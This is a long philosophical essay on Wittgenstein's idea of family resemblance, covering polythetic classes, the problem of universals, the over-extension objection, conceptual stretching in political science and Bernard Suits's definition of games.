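Biologists had a practical reason to be interested in such groups, because a mutation or an injury can remove almost any of a species' typical features from a particular animal. In 1959 the American philosopher Morton Beckner described a kind of group, defined by a list of properties, that would allow for this. Each individual has a large but unspecified number of the listed properties, each property belongs to a large number of individuals, and no property belongs to every individual. C. J. van Rijsbergen quotes these conditions in *Automatic Classification*, a chapter from a textbook on searching for documents by computer.

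The biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath made this idea part of numerical taxonomy, a method of classifying organisms by scoring many characters and calculating overall similarity. They called such groups "polythetic", and groups that share a defining set of features "monothetic". They also relaxed Beckner's third condition, so that a polythetic group may happen to have a feature in common as long as membership does not depend on it. This makes the term more useful, since otherwise a group could stop being polythetic when the only animal lacking some feature died. Bambrough had made the same point about the four objects left when ACDE disappears.

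The British anthropologist Rodney Needham brought the distinction into the study of societies. Needham (1982) argued in *Circumstantial Deliveries* that anthropologists were wrong to define institutions such as marriage by a feature that every case must have. Marriages have characteristic features, but he thought none of them is essential to recognising a marriage. He described the members of a polythetic class as each having "a preponderance of the defining features".

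Needham saw that we can infer less from one member of such a group to another. Whatever holds of one photon, the smallest unit of light, holds of any other, so a physicist can study one and draw conclusions about the rest. He thought that nobody could substitute one case for another in this way when classifying social facts. The last column of the table suggests that this loss is a matter of degree. If all the admitted combinations are equally common, a member of the four-out-of-five group has feature A with a probability of about 83 per cent. With a bare majority, at least three out of five, the figure is 69 per cent, and with a threshold of one it is 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. In real groups features often go together, as feathers and beaks do, and then we can infer a good deal more from a name. Needham's contrast between nature and society is also too neat, because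 biologists had developed polythetic classes to deal with plants and animals.

Replying to Needham, Barden (1976) argued in *Discriminating Classes* that the principle of a class is not a feature of its members. This helps explain how a threshold definition can unite a group when no listed feature is common to all its members. "At least four of these five" is a rule for sorting objects by their features, and we need not add it to the list as a sixth. A critic who says that *something* must unite the group is right if a rule will do, but may still be wrong to expect a feature that every member shares.

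### Joining things through intermediates

Computer scientists have used the chain to sort items. In *On Philomatics and Psychomatics for Combining Philosophy and Psychology with Mathematics*, Ghojogh and Babaie (2023) proposed using family resemblance for clustering, which means dividing items into groups that nobody has labelled in advance. Amanpour and Ghojogh published a working version in January 2026, in *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm*. Each item is a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a dot on a page, and the program works as follows.

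1. It finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours for every item.
2. It scores how closely the item resembles each neighbour and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. It links two items if their score reaches a chosen threshold. Only one of the two needs to have the other among its nearest neighbours, because requiring both could break a chain.
4. It puts items into the same cluster if one can get from one to the other along the links, however many steps that takes.

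The user does not have to specify the number of clusters, but the threshold largely determines it. For dots arranged in two intertwined spirals, a threshold of 0.9 produced many clusters, 0.7 produced six, and 0.6 produced the correct two.

Amanpour and Ghojogh compared the program with eleven standard methods on six small artificial datasets. Three of these were a pair of spirals, a pair of circles and a pair of crescents, and the other three each contained three clouds of dots with varying shapes. Their program found the intended groups, while some of the standard methods failed, especially on the curved shapes. They showed these results as pictures without measuring accuracy and did not try the program on real data.

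The spirals are an ideal case for chains. Two dots at opposite ends of one arm may be further apart than two dots on different arms, but an unbroken line of dots runs along each arm, and the space between the arms is empty. If a few stray dots filled the gap, the program could join both spirals into one cluster. If we take one object for each of the 32 combinations of Bambrough's five features and link any two that differ in a single feature, all 32 also belong to one cluster. We can get from ABCDE to ABCD, ABC, AB, A and finally an object with no features at all.

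The program therefore joins unlike things through chains of intermediates, as it was designed to do. A stricter threshold can cut the weaker links. The program can also mark very small clusters as outliers, but this doesn't remove a bridge between two large ones. An automatic method for choosing the threshold adds a score for keeping near neighbours together to a score for avoiding tiny or unequal clusters. By Amanpour and Ghojogh's formulas, both scores are highest when everything is in a single cluster. If even one pair of near neighbours is split between two groups, merging the groups scores higher than keeping them apart.

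### Bambrough and the problem of universals

Bambrough thought family resemblance had solved the problem of universals, which is the question of what justifies us in applying one general word to many separate things. Hommen describes the two traditional answers. Realists say that things fall under the same word exactly when they share a feature, but they then have to explain how one feature, such as redness, can be wholly present in a poppy and a pillar box at the same time. Nominalists say that things fall under the same word because people have agreed to group them together, which makes the grouping seem arbitrary.

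The nominalist says that games have nothing in common except that we *call* them games, and the realist says that they must have something in common besides being games. In Bambrough's view, both assumed that a word could have an objective justification only if everything it named shared some element, and he rejected that assumption. On his reading, Wittgenstein says that games have nothing in common except that they *are* games. As Webb explains, Bambrough extended this to books, chairs and even red things.

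To show that he was not a nominalist, Bambrough imagined using the word "alpha" for the star Sirius, his fountain pen, the Parthenon, the colour red, the number five and the letter Z. These would have nothing in common but the name. He could teach the word only by going through the list, and someone who had watched him label five of the objects could not predict the sixth. But a child who has seen several games can recognise others, so Bambrough concluded that games must have real similarities for the child to follow.

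This is the best part of his case, and it refutes the view that games are like alphas, but few nominalists need to hold that view. Ghojogh and Babaie define nominalism as the view that there are no universals, only resemblances between particular things. By that definition, Bambrough's theory looks like a version of nominalism from the start.

Raatzsch reaches a similar verdict by asking whether being a game is the same as being called one, where "called" refers to the settled practice of a whole community. If it is the same, Bambrough has repeated the nominalist's answer, and if it is different, he has told us something about games but has not explained what justifies our use of the word. Raatzsch thinks the two are the same for existing games, because a community cannot be wrong about which of its activities are games, though it can misapply a term with fixed scientific criteria. This is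 hard to accept, since children who skipped rope in a society with no word for games would still be playing one. Bambrough could say that "game" is the right word for skipping because skipping is a game, but he would then have to say what makes it one.

Raatzsch also denies that the things a word applies to need even overlapping similarities. The objects that a religious community calls relics may have no more in common than the alphas do, yet its members can learn and teach the word because they do much more with relics than label them. This example is weaker than it seems, because relics share a kind of history. A bone and a strip of cloth may not resemble each other at all, but both are relics because they supposedly came from a holy person or touched one. A learner who understands this can apply the word to new cases. Bambrough's letters could stand for historical connections as well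 as visible features, though his own examples do not suggest this.

The letters cause a more serious difficulty. ABCD and ABCE are similar because they have A in common. If A is "competitive", a realist will ask what makes both chess and tennis competitive, which raises the problem of universals again, this time about features rather than games. Bambrough might answer that competitive things have nothing in common except that they are competitive. But that answer doesn't rely on overlapping similarities, and if it is good enough for A, it was already good enough for games without the diagram.

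Hommen notices that Bambrough's final answer drops the overlapping similarities, and defends him by taking the answer literally. On this reading, games share a nature, but it is too basic to break down into features, and we can express it only by calling them games. Hommen finds support for this in Wittgenstein's remarks on colours and faces, where a person can see a likeness without being able to say what it consists in. This essentialism is more radical than the traditional kind, and Hommen concedes that it at best denies the metaphysical problem instead of solving it. An earlier critic, Nicholas Griffin, had called Bambrough's position "either a particularly obscure or a particularly trivial form of essentialism". It is also of little use in a dispute over a movement, because agreeing that fascist regimes have being fascist in common would not settle a dispute about fascism.

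## If everything resembles everything else, what limits the group?

Bambrough's five objects form a neat group partly because he gave them only five features to share. Real things have any number of features, and critics of family resemblance argue that any two of them are alike in some respect. If resembling some game were enough to make a thing a game, everything would be a game. Prien (2004), in *Family Resemblances*, gives the example of going for a walk. Like tennis, a walk is recreational, exercises the body and produces nothing useful, but it is not a game.

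The over-extension objection is that similarity cannot limit a group, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Simple counting shows how bad the problem is if every property matters equally. If any grouping of chess, tennis and the Battle of Hastings counts as a property, even "being chess or the Battle of Hastings", there are eight properties, ranging from one that none of the three has to one that all three have. Chess and tennis share two of these, the one that belongs only to that pair and the one that belongs to all three. Chess and the Battle of Hastings also share two, so by this count chess is no more like tennis than it is like a battle. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the same for any number of things and named the result after the ugly duckling, which would be as much like a swan as two swans are like each other.

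People don't treat every shared property as a resemblance. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, cites the philosopher Heather Gert, who denies that resembling something is the same as sharing properties with it. In her example, an apple and a computer are both on her desk and neither is a unicorn, but these facts don't make them resemble each other. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker similarly reply that only *relevant* similarities justify calling something a game.

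This reply does not answer the objection. Winning and losing must be relevant, since Wittgenstein mentions them, but as Al Zoubi points out, wars and competitions for jobs also have winners and losers. War also has more of the features on Wittgenstein's list than the children's dance ring-a-ring-a-roses does. It involves competition, skill and luck as well as winning and losing, while the dance has only amusement, so any threshold low enough to admit the dance also admits war. Giving amusement extra weight does not help, because if amusement alone makes the dance a game, it also makes watching a comedy a game. We can add more features to the list, but we then need a reason for choosing those features and not others.

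Hommen answers that games share a nature too basic to analyse. Stock traders and poker players both use real money, but Hommen holds that only the poker players use it playfully, because poker has a playful nature and trading does not. This answer works only if we can recognise playfulness without first deciding what counts as a game. If we do, a professional who plays poker to pay the rent may seem much less playful about money than an amateur who buys shares for the thrill.

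A definition would not remove all such difficulties, because people still have to apply the words in it. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2, continues from 1000 to 1004, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Ramirez Calle (2020), in *Meaning under the threat of paradox on two fronts*, treats this puzzle about rules and the over-extension objection as two forms of one threat to meaning. Still, the definition of "bachelor" excludes married men in practice, and a defender of family resemblance has to explain what excludes wars from the class of games.

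### A history of extensions

Most readers take Wittgenstein to mean that overlapping similarities make it correct to call something a game. Al Zoubi contrasts this with two other readings of §§65–67. One is the historical reading defended by J. F. M. Hunter and Prien, in which Wittgenstein was describing how words come to cover new things. Prien points to the words "hitherto" and "extend" in the remarks on numbers in §67, which suggest a process over time.

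Prien imagines how this might have happened with the complex numbers. Mathematicians knew only the real numbers, and they took it as a rule that numbers can be ordered along a line. Complex numbers broke the rule, so at first mathematicians called them "numbers" only in scare quotes, much as someone might call philosophy a "game". But no other word fitted them either, and mathematicians had to change their language somehow. Similarities to the real numbers did not cause this change, but they led mathematicians to extend the word "number" rather than another word, because they could add and multiply complex numbers as they did real ones.

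On this account, similarity is necessary but not sufficient for extending a word. A walk is like tennis in several ways, but we already have a word for walks and don't have to call them games. Wennerberg, who had proposed a similar reading in 1967, added that a new thing may resemble the members of several groups. People then make a sort of decision, which is like a convention but not completely arbitrary.

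Al Zoubi objects that this describes what happened without explaining it. The fact that some things were left out does not answer a critic who says that similarity alone would let everything in, since it only confirms that something besides similarity was at work. Hunter answers that we have learned how to use the word, and that appealing to similarities will not settle hard cases. But he does not say what we learn, or how the people who taught us came to draw the distinction.

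The complaint is only partly fair to Prien. We can add, subtract, multiply and divide fractions made from polynomials, such as (x + 1)/(x² + 3), and put them in an order that fits their arithmetic, so they behave more like ordinary numbers than the complex numbers do. Mathematicians do not call them numbers, and Prien can explain this because they were already classed as functions. Matrices are harder to explain. Arthur Cayley worked out their arithmetic in 1858, fifteen years after Hamilton devised quaternions, but mathematicians counted quaternions as numbers and gave matrices a separate name. One can find a difference afterwards, since we can divide by every nonzero quaternion but not by every nonzero matrix. However, the polynomial fractions pass that test too. Prien accepts that a community may coin a new word instead of stretching an old one, but the theory does not predict which it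 will do.

Prien also admits that such a theory is empirical and might be false, and doubts that Wittgenstein seriously meant to defend it. Wittgenstein introduces his answer with "Well, perhaps". On Prien's reading, he wanted to treat a grand question about essences as an ordinary one about the history of a word. This reading protects Wittgenstein from the objection, but it does not help anyone who wants to use family resemblance to decide what belongs in a group.

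The history of a word also includes extensions that hardly anyone now accepts. From 1928 the Communist International called social democrats "social fascists" because it believed they played a similar role to fascists in protecting capitalism. A history of the word "fascist" has to mention this, but that past use is no reason to count social democrats as fascists.

### Relations other than similarity

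Al Zoubi prefers a third reading, in which similarity is one of several relations that can connect a family. In §65 Wittgenstein writes of "relationships", and elsewhere he describes families of cases of reading and of meanings of "good" without mentioning resemblance. Gert finds it more natural to think of numbers as connected by mathematical relations, such as addition and squaring, than by likeness. Al Zoubi therefore proposes the broader term "family concept" for any word whose instances are connected by various relations and not by a common feature. Wittgenstein's writings from the 1930s mention only similarities, so he may have changed his mind later.

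This fits the text of §65 well but, as Al Zoubi recognises, it makes over-extension harder to prevent. Relations are even easier to find than similarities. For example, multiplication connects 3 with 6, but also with a matrix and with the price of three loaves of bread.

Gert more usefully suggests that you resemble your parents because of how you are related to them, not the reverse. Birth, marriage and adoption determine who belongs to a human family, so a stranger who has the family nose is not a member. If other kinds of family work the same way, resemblance is evidence of membership, but something else limits the group.

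Al Zoubi replies that this conflicts with Gert's own claim that resemblance can be one of the relations that *make* a family, and sees no sign that Wittgenstein meant "family" to imply common descent. Hans Sluga thinks Wittgenstein conflated kinship and similarity. Whatever Wittgenstein meant, Gert's picture has an advantage for anyone defining a movement. Letters, membership lists and publishers' records can show who learned from whom, whereas almost any two writers are alike in some way.

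### What the word is for

Another reply is that people's purposes determine which similarities matter. J. E. Bellaimey argued in 1990 that a concept takes shape through an interaction between the features of things and the needs of the people who talk about them. His example, which Al Zoubi quotes, comes from Bambrough, who imagines South Sea islanders with many words for trees but none for the species that botanists recognise. They give one name to trees that a visitor would separate into several species, and they call a plantation "mixed" when the visitor sees only one species. They may classify trees by use, such as boat-building or house-building, so that height, thickness and maturity matter more to them than species.

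The example explains why the islanders ignore most of the similarities between trees, and why a botanist ignores different ones. But it also brings back a common feature, because all boat-building trees are suitable for building boats, which is why the islanders call them that. This suitability is an essence, although it concerns what people can do with the trees and not their botany. Bambrough needs a purpose that picks out the relevant similarities without itself being what the members share. Such a purpose is hard to find for "game", a word people use when they organise a sports day, choose a present for a child or accuse a colleague of not being serious.

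Gert traces the limit to what Wittgenstein called a "form of life", the activities and reactions that speakers of a language share. A child can learn to group things as we do only if it already experiences the world in much the same way. Al Zoubi leaves open whether a shared form of life explains more than the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's principles of classification, and suggests that the answer may vary from concept to concept.

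Shared reactions explain why we seldom argue about whether a war is a game. They are less useful when people want a word for different purposes. An official who has to decide which parties to ban needs a definition of fascism that a court can apply. A historian of the 1920s may want one that helps explain why certain parties imitated each other. The official and the historian can reasonably choose different features, so if a party meets only one of their definitions, neither of them has necessarily made a mistake.

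### Ducks, geese and swans

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought we learn what belongs to a group partly by learning what belongs to rival groups. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) describes his favourite example, a child learning to tell ducks, geese and swans apart. An adult points to birds and names them, the child tries to do the same, and the adult corrects the mistakes.

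The child has to notice how ducks differ from geese as well as how they resemble each other. Wild ducks and wild geese are both brown, and domestic ducks and geese can both be white, so the child also needs differences such as the size of the bird or the shape of its beak. Kuhn concluded that we learn words such as "duck" and "goose" together, in what Andersen and colleagues call contrast sets. People can sort all the birds in the same way while using different features. The child may go by colour and beak, and the teacher by beak and neck.

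Contrast helps explain why war is not a game. Chess and football both involve winning and losing, but war does too, so we have to distinguish them from war by other features, such as whether the two sides agreed to take part and whether they are trying to kill each other. We need different features again to distinguish games from competitions for jobs. A feature that connects members of a group therefore may not help distinguish them from a particular neighbouring group.

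However, a contrast set limits a group only where the set includes a rival group. A child who knows the words for ducks, geese and swans will probably call a coot a duck until someone teaches it the word "coot". The sets themselves also change. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun, the Moon and Mars as planets, in contrast to the fixed stars. The Copernicans classed the Sun with the stars and put the Moon in a new category, satellites, although both resembled Mars as much as before.

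*Conceptual Development and Dynamic Realism* (Andersen, 2012) examines a condition that Kuhn attached to his account. There must be "empty perceptual space" between the families, as there is between ducks and geese, with hardly any birds falling in between. Kuhn thought that if the families merged gradually into one another, our success in naming their members would be evidence that we were relying on common characteristics. Waterfowl largely meet this condition, and games and wars meet it fairly well, although duels and medieval tournaments fall between them. Political movements often do not, because politicians borrow from their rivals. Interwar Europe had many parties that were partly conservative and partly fascist, and we cannot classify them by contrasting the clearest examples of each.

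### Features that belong together

If there is a gap between ducks and geese, something must maintain it. The American philosopher Richard Boyd offered an explanation in the 1980s and 1990s with his theory of homeostatic property clusters. Biologists call a process homeostatic if it keeps something steady, such as body temperature. In such a cluster, certain features tend to occur together, although a member may lack any one of them. This is because some of the features make the others more likely, or because underlying mechanisms keep producing them together.

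Boyd's main example was biological species. Mallards are alike because they breed with one another, inherit their features from common ancestors and develop under similar conditions. A mallard that hatches with unusual colouring is still a mallard, because the same processes produced it. A wooden decoy may look more like a typical mallard than this bird does, but only because a carver made it that way. Boyd can therefore accept that many similarities exist and still dismiss them. The appeal to "relevant" similarities could not do this without some account of relevance.

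Scientists often find a cluster before they know what holds it together. Andersen gives the example of Wilhelm Röntgen, who in 1895 was experimenting with cathode rays in a glass tube covered with cardboard. He noticed a coated screen glowing across the laboratory, too far away for cathode rays to reach. At first he knew only that the cause could travel a long way and pass through things, so he supposed it was a new kind of ray. He then found that the rays went through a book of about a thousand pages, passed less easily through aluminium, were almost stopped by thin sheets of lead, and blackened photographic plates.

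The historian Jed Buchwald calls a classification robust when instruments that work in different ways pick out the same class. Röntgen's new class was robust because whatever made the screen glow also darkened the plates. According to Andersen, the next step is often a theory of why the features go together. For X-rays, that theory eventually supplied something close to an essence, since they are electromagnetic waves of very short wavelength. A cluster of features may therefore be a sign of a common nature that nobody has found yet.

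If a single mechanism produced all the members of a group and nothing else, it would be their essence, but Boyd allowed for several mechanisms, not all of which need affect every member. One can then raise the over-extension objection again by asking how similar the mechanisms have to be. Biologists can investigate this for mallards. It is much less clear what mechanism would keep amusement, skill and competition together in games. Movements are more promising, because newspapers, congresses and teachers can keep a set of beliefs together, and historians can find out whether they did.

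### Stretching a concept

Political scientists ran into over-extension when they began to compare large numbers of countries. In 1970 Giovanni Sartori named the distortion that results when scholars apply a concept to cases it does not fit "conceptual stretching". His remedy, which Collier and Mahon (1993) call climbing a ladder of generality in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, is to give up some of the concept's defining attributes so that it covers more cases. For example, Max Weber treated patrimonial authority, in which a ruler runs the state like a private household, as one type of traditional authority. A researcher whose new cases fit "patrimonial" badly can describe the whole set as traditional. Mair (2008) notes that scholars can also go down the ladder and use concepts with more defining attributes when they compare fewer cases.

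Sartori's method assumes that all the cases share the attributes that remain. In *G.Satori's Concept Ladder and its Criticisms*, Ooki mentions David Collier and Gary Goertz among the scholars who reply that some concepts do not fit this scheme. Collier and Mahon use six imaginary cases, A to F, to show what can go wrong. The cases follow Bambrough's pattern, but with six attributes instead of five. A lacks only the sixth attribute, B only the fifth, and so on to F, which lacks only the first.

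A researcher who studies A first will define the concept by attributes 1 to 5. The researcher must then drop attribute 5 to include B and attribute 4 to include C. By the time F is added, no attributes are left and the concept seems worthless, even though any two cases share four attributes. Collier and Mahon recommend looking at all the cases together instead. They also insist that the researcher find out how the attributes are connected, since otherwise nothing justifies keeping the category.

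Sometimes the same attribute also takes different forms in different cases. Collier and Mahon cite a 1969 study of political participation in five countries by Norman Nie, G. Bingham Powell and Kenneth Prewitt. Membership of a political party meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so Nie, Powell and Prewitt counted Americans' involvement in election campaigns instead. This is reasonable if campaigning plays the same part in American politics as party membership does in the other four countries. But a researcher who could freely substitute one attribute for another would never have to leave a country out.

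Adjectives can create a similar difficulty. Collier and Mahon describe democracy as a combination of effective participation, limits on state power and, on some accounts, relative social equality. "Participatory democracy" requires only participation, "liberal democracy" requires participation and limits on state power, and "popular democracy" requires participation and equality. Here an adjective makes the concept *broader*, because each type leaves something out. Unlike the six imaginary cases, however, all three types share a feature, participation.

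Philippe Schmitter and Terry Karl used such types to classify 24 countries that had recently begun to democratise. They classed eight as "populist" or "electoralist" democracies but treated six of those as marginal, in some cases because the country had not yet reached the minimum for democracy. An adjective that covers countries below that minimum may be useful, as "decoy" is in "decoy duck", but it should not lead anyone to count them as democracies.

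### Choosing the features, the weights and the threshold

Collier and Mahon's six cases also show how much the limits of a group depend on how it is defined. Six attributes allow 64 combinations. The table compares several definitions that a researcher might adopt.

| Definition | Cases admitted | Combinations admitted |
|---|---|---|
| All six attributes | None | 1 |
| All of attributes 1 to 5 | A | 2 |
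| At least four of attributes 1 to 5 | A to F | 12 |
| At least five of the six | A to F | 7 |
| At least four of the six | A to F | 22 |
| At least five of the six, including attribute 1 | A to E | 6 |
| Five points, with attribute 1 worth two | A to F | 17 |

On Sartori's ladder, adding an attribute to a definition can only reduce the number of cases, but with a threshold definition it can increase the number. If the list contains attributes 1 to 5 and all five are required, only A qualifies. If the researcher adds attribute 6 but still requires only five, all the cases qualify. Goertz pointed out this reversal in *Social Science Concepts* (2006). So a long list of features, which looks demanding, may be very easy to satisfy.

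The choice of features also depends on where the researcher starts. Someone who begins by listing A's attributes will regard A as the pure case and the other five as imperfect copies, while someone who begins with F will list attributes 2 to 6 and regard F as the pure case. None of the six cases is inherently more central than the others.

Weights matter most for F, the only case without attribute 1. Suppose the researcher considers this attribute especially important and gives it two points and each of the others one. Cases A to E then have six points and F has five. A pass mark of six excludes F. Lowering it to five lets F back in, but it also admits ten combinations that have only four attributes, because the extra point for attribute 1 makes up for the lack of a fifth.

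A researcher who knows in advance which cases should belong can nearly always find a definition that admits them. The researcher can exclude F by making attribute 1 essential, or admit it by accepting any five attributes. To test the definition, the researcher has to settle the list of attributes, their weights and the threshold before looking at the disputed cases. A case must then be able to fail, even if the researcher expected it to pass.

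This is of little use if the attributes are matters of opinion. Two people who disagree about whether a country belongs to the group should still be able to agree on whether it has attribute 3. "Holds elections in which the government can lose" is a better attribute in this respect than "has a democratic spirit", which has the same fault as Hommen's playfulness.

The researcher also has to test the definition on things that clearly do not belong to the group, because a list of features drawn only from members will often include some that rival groups share. For example, a definition of games should be tested on wars, and a definition of democracy on dictatorships that hold elections. If a clear outsider fits the definition, the researcher has to revise it and then test the new version on cases not used to revise it.

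Even a definition that sorts every case correctly may only reproduce a list of names that people had already agreed on. Röntgen's classification did more, because rays that he had picked out by their penetrating power turned out to affect photographic plates. A political scientist could similarly predict that governments with at least five of the six attributes last longer than governments with four. If they do not, the threshold may still be convenient, but it does not help predict how long governments last. The researcher could also check each combination separately. If the prediction held for A to E but failed for F, which lacks attribute 1, there would be some reason to suspect that attribute 1 accounted for the longer survival of the others, and the researcher could test this by looking for other cases without it.

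## Do games have something in common after all?

A good definition of games would have to include the card game patience and exclude war. Several philosophers think that such a definition exists and that Wittgenstein missed it because he stopped looking too soon. The best known is Bernard Suits, who wrote the comic dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978). Juul (2013), in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game*, quotes Suits's jibe that Wittgenstein had decided beforehand that games were indefinable, so "his look was fleeting, and he saw very little".

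### Patience and fortune-telling

Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, argued that Wittgenstein had looked in the wrong place for what games have in common. Suppose a woman shuffles a pack of cards, lays them out in piles and moves them from pile to pile. If she says that she is telling fortunes, you cannot insist that she is playing a game, however much her movements resemble patience. Similarly, an angry fight between two boys is not a game, even if it looks very like a wrestling match.

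Like Gert, Mandelbaum thought that relatives are a family because of how they are related, not because they look alike. They have a common ancestry, which nobody can see in their faces. Games might also share something that we cannot see by watching them, such as the purpose for which people invented them. Mandelbaum's example was the purpose of absorbing players or spectators in something of no practical use. A rule book would not mention this purpose, because its author assumes that readers already know what a game is and why they might want to play one.

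Mandelbaum agreed that we have to look and see whether games share such a feature, rather than assume that they must, but he wanted us to look at origins, uses and intentions as well as at balls, cards and numbers of players. The purpose he suggested is too broad as it stands, since novels and concerts also absorb people without any practical aim.

Mandelbaum was a little unfair to Wittgenstein, who asked whether all games are amusing, which a rule book wouldn't tell us either. *Mandelbaum: Criticism of Anti-Essentialism in Art* defends Wittgenstein in another way, by appealing to his distinction between seeing and "seeing as". We can see one drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, so noticing a likeness does not always mean spotting a visible feature. But this does not answer the fortune-teller example. Someone may see her card layout as a game of patience and still be wrong, because whether it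 is one depends on what she is doing and why.

### Rules, needs and roles

Other philosophers have proposed that all games have rules, that they serve human needs, or that they play a particular role in human life. Raatzsch, who collects these suggestions in *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, answers the suggestion about needs with Wittgenstein's remark about tools. Someone might say that all tools modify something, since a hammer modifies the position of a nail and a saw the shape of a board. A ruler would then have to modify our knowledge of a thing's length. We learn nothing about tools by stretching "modify" to cover them all. Raatzsch is less sure how to answer the suggestion about rules.

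Manser (1967), in *Games and Family Resemblances*, made the best case that games have a role in common. A child may bounce a ball for fun and Galileo may bounce one to study falling bodies, but only the child is playing. The same speeches can be a game in a student debate but not in the House of Commons, where much depends on the result. Manser thought that a game is marked off from the rest of life, sometimes by a line around a field and sometimes just by the words "Let's play", and that what happens in it is not meant to have effects outside. He explained the similarities Wittgenstein had noticed by arguing that people are much alike, so they amuse themselves in similar ways. On this view, the similarities result from the role games play and are not what makes something a game.

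Manser also thought that "look and see" was a vaguer instruction than it seems. A child asked to pick the odd one out of cricket, chess, soccer, walking and polo might choose walking, because it is not a game, or chess, because it is the only indoor activity. We can compare games only because we already know roughly which activities to include and what sort of likeness to look for.

Midgley, in *The Game Game*, agreed up to a point with Manser and with Haig Khatchadourian, who had stressed pleasure. But she noted that even together, pleasure and separation from ordinary life do not distinguish games, since they also apply to watching television, fancying wine and a miser's delight in his gold. She also thought Manser exaggerated the separation, since chess was the business of Bobby Fischer's life and people sometimes get killed when the Glasgow football clubs Rangers and Celtic play each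 other. Midgley saw games as, among other things, ritualised conflicts. That description fits football better than patience, but it explains why she thought nobody could replace football with lawn tennis and keep everything else the same.

She had another argument that we must know what games have in common. Philosophers, including Wittgenstein, speak metaphorically of "language-games", and she thought a metaphor hardly works unless we have a clear idea of the thing it comes from. "He's a sort of a Borgia" is a useful warning about a dinner invitation because we think the Borgias had more in common than their looks. However, a metaphor can rely on a few features of typical cases, so people can call a marriage a battlefield without knowing what all battlefields share.

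### Suits's definition

In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) offered a hidden feature of the kind Mandelbaum had recommended looking for. He gave four conditions for playing a game, which he considered individually necessary and together sufficient.

1. **Goal.** The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole or one runner crossing a line before the others. Suits called this the "pre-lusory" goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for "game". It is not the same as winning, because a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning the race.
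2. **Means.** The player uses only permitted means. A golfer may hit the ball with a club.
3. **Rules.** The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. The golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and the runner may not trip a rival.
4. **Attitude.** The player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits called this the "lusory attitude".

His shorter and, he admitted, less accurate version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

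A game's rules can be too loose or too tight. If they forbid nothing, there is no game, and if they require runners to stay on the track but put the finish line off it, nobody can play. Rules also differ from advice such as "keep your eye on the ball", because a golfer who ignores that advice is still playing golf, though badly, while one who drops the ball in the hole by hand is not.

The attitude separates games from activities that look like them. Suits imagines that Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert and resents a rule against going through B, which is on the quickest route. Jones is also going to C but wants to keep the rule. He has no particular interest in being at C and is trying to get there before Robinson without going through B. Similarly, running for a bus is not ordinarily a game, but it becomes one when someone deliberately leaves home late to race the timetable.

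This also excludes the fortune-teller, who may follow strict rules for laying out cards but doesn't follow them to make a goal harder to reach. War is excluded for a similar reason. Suits observes that governments refrain from using nuclear weapons because of the further consequences, whereas runners stay off the infield even though it is perfectly safe.

### Wittgenstein's own examples

Patience has no competition between players, but Suits's definition does not require any. In many versions the goal is to get the cards into four suits in order. The quickest way would be to pick up the pack and sort it, but the rules forbid this, and the player accepts the rules for the sake of the challenge. Clock patience is harder to fit to the definition, because it leaves the player no choices. Suits said that games of pure chance "almost conform" to his definition. He did not list skill among his conditions,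 but it is hard to see how anyone can *attempt* to get a result that no permitted move makes more likely. Simple dice games raise the same problem.

The child throwing a ball at a wall may or may not be playing a game in Suits's sense. Ridge (2019), in *Play and games*, explains that Suits recognised "open" games, which have no goal that ends them. In endless ping-pong, for example, the players try to keep the ball going. A child who tries to make as many catches as possible is playing a game of this sort, since it would be easier to hold on to the ball. A child who throws it idly is not, and Suits could call this play rather than a game. That sounds natural in English, but Wittgenstein was writing about *Spiele*, and Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, points out that the German word covers both play and games. A definition of the narrower English word may therefore miss part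 of what Wittgenstein was asking about.

Johnson and Hudecki, in *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position*, deny that even a game of catch between two people needs rules. Nobody can cheat at catch, and a parent who says "Throw the ball back" is describing the game, not citing a rule. One could say that each player has to throw the ball so that the other can catch it, but Johnson and Hudecki regard this as a generalisation made afterwards about what the players do. People can follow rules that they never state, as they do when they speak grammatically, so this argument isn't decisive. A parent who always walked over and handed the child the ball would not be playing catch, which suggests that the game does rule out the easiest way to pass the ball.

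Suits excluded ring-a-ring-a-roses. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, quotes the Grasshopper's verdict that it is a kind of dance to singing and "no more a game than *Swan Lake* is". Juul used to exclude it too, but had second thoughts after playing it with his toddler son. He remembered Brian Sutton-Smith, a scholar of play, telling him that two- and three-year-olds find it hard to coordinate the dancing and all fall down at the same time, and that they sometimes fail. If falling down together is their aim, the definition seems to fit, because sitting down straight away would be easier than singing and circling first. The same song might then be a game for a toddler and a dance for an older sister, though English speakers call it a game in both cases.

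The definition also covers things that English speakers don't usually call games. Hurka, who defends Suits, accepts that it includes mountain climbing, since a climber would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Johnson and Hudecki add racing, high-jumping and competitive swimming. They also endorse an earlier objection about chess, which everyone agrees is a game. The goal of chess is checkmate. We can describe any one checkmate as an arrangement of wooden pieces, but only the rules explain why thousands of different arrangements count as the same result, so it is doubtful that chess has a goal we can describe independently of the game. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) concludes that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

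### McGinn's case against family resemblance

The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that Suits refuted Wittgenstein. According to Johnson and Hudecki, McGinn deals with the awkward cases by saying that Suits was trying to capture the essence of games, not how people commonly use the word. They reply that this begs the question, because Wittgenstein doubted that every word has an essence to capture. The reply is fair, but McGinn could answer it by showing that Suits's grouping explains something that the ordinary grouping does not.

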